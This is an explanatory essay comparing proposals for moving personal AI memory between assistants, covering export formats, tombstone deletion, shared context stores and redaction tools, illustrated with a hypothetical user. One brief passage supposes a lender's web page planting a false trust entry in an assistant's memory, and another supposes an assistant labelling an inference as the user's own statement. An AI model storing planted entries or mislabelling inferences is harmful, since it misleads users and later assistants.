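The Attention Profiling Markup Language (APML), which a small group of web developers promoted from about 2007, was a file format for a person's interests. Each interest had a score, a date and the name of the program that had calculated the score. The file kept interests the person had declared separate from those software had inferred from their reading. Users could also keep separate profiles for home and work. A few blog readers and start-ups adopted APML, but the large sites whose recommendations depended on such data did not, so users had almost nowhere to use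 the file. The scores were also hard to reuse because programs could calculate them differently, so a score of 0.8 for "jazz" from one program might not be comparable to the same score from another.

Solid, a project that the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee started in the 2010s, replaced the file with a *pod*, an online store under the user's control. Applications ask the user for permission to read or write parts of the pod, which she can later withdraw. According to the Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a two-day meeting at Stanford University, three things held such pods back: the trouble of hosting one's own store, an immature range of applications, and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. Users also had to keep adding data deliberately, and old entries went stale.

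The workshop's participants think language models change this, because people already tell assistants about themselves and any model can read a plain sentence. Language models do seem to make a store easier to fill, but they don't solve APML's problem, which was that the companies with the most data had no reason to accept anyone else's file.

### A common format for conversations

Current work on a format for AI chats began in 2024, when Inflection, which makes the chatbot Pi, was turning towards business customers. It worked with the Data Transfer Initiative to let Pi's users take their data with them. The Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* reported that there was then one provider with a structured export, a "hodgepodge" of other solutions, and no structured way to import anything. The Initiative wanted companies to build importers first and then agree on a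 lasting data model.

According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Open infrastructure*, the organization's AI Conversation Schema now specifies how to record messages, context and metadata. The 2024 plan was to build such a schema into the Data Transfer Project, open-source software that has moved data directly between online services since 2018 and connects more than a dozen of them. If twelve services each needed a converter for every other service's format, they would need 132 converters. With a shared format, they would need only 24, because each service would need one exporter and one importer.

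AI may make this saving less important. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) points out that if an importer can interpret data in any format, there is no need to agree on a data model. The tools that Google and Anthropic released in March 2026 support this point, since they work without the old provider's agreement. But even a good model can't recover what the exporter left out, such as a mark showing that an entry was a guess. A standard is useful mainly because it can require the exporter to include such information.

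The conversation schema doesn't do this for profiles, because it describes chats. It would carry Marta's questions about savings accounts and the assistant's replies, so a reader could at least tell who wrote what, but it would also carry everything else she typed.

### Portable AI Memory

*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) proposed a format for the profile itself. Each entry is a sentence with fields attached. Marta's entry about money might look like this.

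| Field | Possible value |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Preference |
| Content | "Prefers financial caution" |
| Status | Active |
| Platform it came from | ChatGPT |
| Extraction method | Inferred by a language model |
| Confidence | 0.7 when saved, 0.4 now |
| Decay | Exponential |
| Conversation | Reference to a chat about savings accounts |
| May be exported | Yes |

A new assistant that received all this could treat the entry as a guess that becomes less reliable over time, and could look up the chat it came from. That would prevent most of the harm the entry can do in a pasted summary.

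However, Gines makes many of the useful fields optional. An entry needs an identifier, a type, its content, a fingerprint of that content, a creation date and the platform it came from. An exporter can omit the extraction method and still produce a valid file. Even an exporter that includes it might not record whether the user stated an entry or an assistant inferred it, because two of the format's five extraction methods, platform export and browser capture, describe only how software copied the entry. A program that reads inferred entries from ChatGPT's archive could truthfully label them all "api_export".

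Some of the other fields are also less informative than they look. The format records how confidence declines but not how fast, so two assistants can start from the same file and calculate different confidence values. Each entry can list which programs may read it, but this is only a request, because any program that has the file can read every line. Gines doesn't specify who decides whether an entry may be exported, so a provider that wanted to keep its inferences could set that field to "no".

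The fingerprint helps an assistant find duplicates. Software converts the sentence to lower case, removes extra spaces and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text does. "Vegetarian" from ChatGPT and "vegetarian" from Gemini get the same code, so the two entries can be merged. "The user is vegetarian" gets a different code and stays as a separate entry.

An owner can also sign the file cryptographically, so a recipient can detect any later change to the entries. This would stop an outsider from adding "Trusts Northgate for personal loans" on the way to Claude. It wouldn't help if the lender's web page had planted the entry in ChatGPT earlier, because Marta would then sign it along with everything else.

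### MacPaw's format and verifiable deletion

In July 2026, three researchers at the software company MacPaw published another format, Portable Memory. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) describes it as a folder of plain text files with 15 kinds of record, including past conversations, facts and a short core profile. The text is the authoritative version, and each receiving system computes its own embeddings from it. A program must keep any field it doesn't recognise and pass it on unchanged. If one assistant marked an entry as inferred and the next had no place for such a mark, a third assistant would still receive the mark. But the paper describes no compulsory label for inferences, so the first assistant may never have added one.

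The core profile is for information that the assistant should see with every question. This saves a new assistant from working out what matters most, but it also seems likely to make the assistant apply preferences where they don't belong.

Deletion is the most original part of the design. When a user deletes an item, the program removes it and writes a *tombstone*, a small record of what it removed, when, why and at whose request. The tombstone also lists everything the program had derived from the item and removed with it. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call this list a "proof-of-reach".

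Suppose Marta has used this format to move to a new assistant. She then goes back to the old one and deletes a chat from her bad weeks in spring. The old assistant had inferred "Afraid of failing at a career change" from that chat and stored an embedding of it. It deletes the chat, the inference and the embedding, and writes a tombstone that lists all three. The next file she sends the new assistant includes the tombstone, and the new assistant must apply all tombstones before it adds anything. This order keeps the chat from coming back if she later loads an April backup that still contains it.

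Gines chose the opposite rule. If an update to a PAM file marks an entry as retracted, the importer must keep the entry and change its status, so that people can trace or undo the change. This suits the entry "vegetarian", which Marta might want to restore. But the second company would also keep the sentence about her fear of failing, marked as withdrawn. MacPaw's format has a middle option for such cases, which deletes the content and keeps only a record of the deletion.

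The word "verifiable" overstates what a tombstone can show, because the deleting program itself writes the list of removed items. A provider with a forgotten backup could produce exactly the same list. MacPaw therefore wants to award a conformance badge only to products that pass a deletion test. Such a test can detect a system that still retrieves a deleted fact, which is a fairly common mistake, but it can't search a company's backups or undo training. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues list how to test unusual retrieval systems as an open question.

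A tombstone also reaches only the assistants that receive a later file. If Marta moved in March and never sends another update, her old assistant's tombstones don't reach the new one. If the new assistant has drawn its own conclusions from the imported chat, it can remove those conclusions only if it recorded where they came from. In the MemShift experiments, updates depended on the same kind of record.

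The format also keeps old versions of facts when new ones replace them, so a program can reconstruct any earlier state of the profile. If Marta corrects "Prefers financial caution" to "saving for course fees until 2027", the old wording stays in the history unless she also deletes it there.

### One request through a shared store

The Stanford workshop proposed a shared context store, the Human Context Protocol, instead of a file. The Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI organised the workshop in March 2026. The design has five components: a store, a permission service, a router that selects what to disclose, an access log, and an interface through which assistants connect.

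Say Marta asks Claude what to cook on Saturday for her sister and two friends. She has allowed Claude to use entries about food and work, but not health or money.

1. Claude sends a search through the interface, along with a digital token that represents Marta's permission.
2. The permission service checks the token and limits the search to food and work.
3. The store holds entries as readable sentences, each with a date, a source, a category and a confidence score. Under food it has "vegetarian" and an old note about a favourite bakery.
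4. The router judges that only "vegetarian" matters for this question and returns nothing else.
5. The log records that Claude read that entry, and when.

Claude then suggests a vegetarian menu that ends with a sugary cake, because "Sister has diabetes" is filed under health. The design lets Marta share that entry just for the evening, but she would have to think of it. The store could prompt her, but it would have to bypass Claude, since telling Claude that a relevant health entry exists would already reveal something.

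If Marta mentions that she now eats fish, Claude can send the change back through the interface. The store should record that she said it herself and resolve the conflict with "vegetarian". The workshop's report calls for a strict separation between what users declare and what models infer, and for inferences to stay visible and correctable so that passing behaviour doesn't become a fixed identity. This goes further than either file format. But the assistant that writes an entry still has to label it honestly. If Claude submitted "Prefers financial caution" as Marta's own statement, the store would have no conversation to check it against.

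Much depends on the router, which has to decide what is relevant before the assistant answers. GPT-5 and other models did badly at a similar task in the experiments on irrelevant preferences. A wrongly omitted entry is also harder to notice than a wrongly included one. Most existing memory systems use models on a company's servers for this, so they must first send the user's private information there. The workshop's participants would prefer a small model on the user's device, supported by fixed rules, and a larger model only with the user's permission.

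The store loses control of an entry once it has released it. Claude could save "vegetarian" in its own memory, and if Marta withdrew her permission the next day, she would only prevent further reading. The workshop's own example has this weakness. A pupil called Alice moves from one maths program to another, which imports her record from the store and fits it to its own curriculum. That program now has a copy. (Alice's record includes a score of 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. Such scores are conclusions about her, so in education the inferences may be the part most worth moving.)

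A single store also makes a break-in more damaging. An intruder who got into Marta's would see what she had told every assistant, and the access log would show when each one had consulted her entries about work or money. Moure and colleagues, who propose a similar memory hub, want security built into the standard, as it is in the system American banks use to share account data. Alternatively, each assistant could keep its own profile and let the others query it. That would remove the central store, but Claude would depend on OpenAI to give full answers to its questions about Marta.

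### Choosing what to send, and to whom

A user who only wants to switch assistants once needs to review her archive before a new company gets it, but she doesn't need a permanent store. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, built Selective Memory, an open-source tool for that review. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the program reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, for example because they concern health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for the new service.

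The tool would probably flag Marta's question about desserts for a diabetic, along with her fairly harmless questions about savings accounts. A late-night message such as "what if I'm no good at it?" contains no obvious keyword, so the tool could easily miss the conversation she would most want to leave behind. A language model would catch more of these messages, but she would have to run one on her computer or send the archive to the kind of company she is trying to protect it from. Whatever she removes, the new assistant may infer the same fear from the chats she keeps.

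Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser who wrote the article, raises two objections from her field. The first is that someone has to decide what counts as sensitive, which depends on the place. In Goma or Aleppo, a person's ethnicity or a protest she attended may be more dangerous to reveal than her bank balance. People who know such places could add rules, since the code is open. The second objection is harder to meet, because the tool needs a full export before it can remove anything. A readable record of everything someone has told an AI could put her in danger if soldiers at a checkpoint search her phone.

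That objection applies to every human-readable format in this section. Gines requires programs to encrypt PAM files when they store them locally, which helps if someone steals the laptop but not if someone forces its owner to unlock it. MacPaw's researchers want users to be able to open their files in any text editor, which lets Marta review hers easily but also lets anyone else who has the folder read them. For people at serious risk, leaving the profile behind may be the only safe choice.

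Other tools make it easier to share more. The Data Transfer Initiative describes context-use, an open-source program from its affiliate Fabric that turns whole ChatGPT archives and Instagram stories into context for AI agents. The program runs locally, and the agent doesn't need access to the user's accounts. But the stated aim is for agents to use "full personal context", which is close to the opposite of revealing only what a task needs.

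With a direct transfer, Marta has no file to lose, but the sending company has to decide whether it can trust the recipient. Zweifel-Keegan (2024), in *Portable Trust*, argued that moving data creates privacy and security risks, and that companies need consistent safeguards against them. The Data Transfer Initiative's Data Trust Registry vets companies so that each sender doesn't have to investigate each recipient from scratch. The registry has completed its pilot phase, but the Initiative is still working out what to examine when vetting AI services and which credentials should count.

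A registry can verify that a company protects its data and checks who is asking for it, but not that an assistant will use Marta's fear of failing only to advise her. It could also slow competition if large providers refused transfers to every start-up that hadn't yet completed the process. And it doesn't affect the files and pasted summaries that people use today, since Marta can paste her profile wherever she likes.

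### The designs against the four demands

| Design | Stated apart from inferred | Only what a task needs | Deletion reaches copies | What a provider gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation schema | Shows who wrote each message | No | Not a described function | Fewer converters to build |
| Portable AI Memory | Yes, but the label is optional | Permissions that a recipient can ignore | No, retracted entries remain | Easier imports |
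| MacPaw's Portable Memory | No compulsory label | Still an open question | Yes, if the recipient gets a later file and complies | Evidence for regulators that it deletes data |
| Human Context Protocol | Yes, if assistants label honestly | Yes, if the router judges well | In the store, but not in assistants' own copies | Access to what users told its rivals |
| Selective Memory | No | Selects by conversation, not by task | No | Little |
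| Data Trust Registry | No | No | No | Less risk of sending data to a careless company |

The designs could work together. A store could export its contents in one of the two profile formats, and Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues consider their format compatible with MCP, which handles requests while an assistant is running. They admit that their format cannot yet give different programs different parts of one memory, and they point to a rival proposal by Ravindran for ideas.

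Four rival formats have appeared in six months. Ravindran's is called Portable Agent Memory, so it shares the abbreviation PAM with Gines's. An engineer submitted another in June 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. In May, someone proposed a group on the subject at the World Wide Web Consortium. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the problem is real and urgent, but having so many formats also gives providers a good excuse to wait and see which one wins.

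### Who has adopted any of this

Zep, a company that sells memory software to developers, argues that portable memory fails because AI companies regard what they remember about users as their main competitive advantage. Zep has an interest in the question, since a shared store would compete with its product. The objection is still awkward for MacPaw, whose researchers name Zep among the memory systems they hope will adopt their format early.

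The adoption figures mostly support Zep. MacPaw wrote both implementations of its format, and the only product that uses it is MacPaw's own memory system, Mnemos. The researchers say that adoption is unproven and that the network effect they argue for doesn't exist yet. They have written converters for ChatGPT's chat archive, Claude's memory files and Mem0, so a developer can get data into the format without any provider's help.

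Gines has done the same for exports from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, though Copilot's yields only conversations. When he published the format in February 2026, no AI provider supported it directly, so getting data out of it is the weak point. To load a PAM file into ChatGPT, a user like Marta still has to paste its contents into her custom instructions or a conversation, and in Claude she has to edit the memory. The confidence scores and the labels for inferences then become ordinary text, if they survive at all.

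The Human Context Protocol is at an earlier stage. The workshop's participants called for open standards first, then trials in education, health and employment services, where they expect the benefits to be easiest to see. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research initiative *Portable Memory* is exploring standards, rules for governing such stores, and reference implementations. CDT describes Selective Memory as a demonstration meant to prompt the big AI companies to act. Users must install the programming language Python and review flagged conversations one by one, so few people are likely to use it as it is.

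Google and Anthropic have each adopted importing in their own way. Slachmuijlder reports that Meta also accepts chat files from other services, although the Meta instructions described earlier cover only data from its own older website. In September 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete" and noted that a post about portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum had attracted little interest. It also cited a June essay by Kevin Bankston of CDT, *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable*, to support the view that companies can do more, especially about imports.

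Regulators could give companies the incentive they lack to make profiles portable. The Data Transfer Initiative says companies now sell the model and the software around it as one service, which makes the user's data harder to separate but means a regulator has only one company to instruct. It thinks portability rules are becoming more likely.

Companies can make some improvements without a standard or a regulator. Anthropic and Google write the prompts their users paste into the old assistant, and either could add a line asking it to mark every entry the user didn't state herself. ChatGPT would get some of these labels wrong, since its profile may not record where each entry came from. But even an unreliable label on "Prefers financial caution" would give Marta a reason to stop and read that entry.
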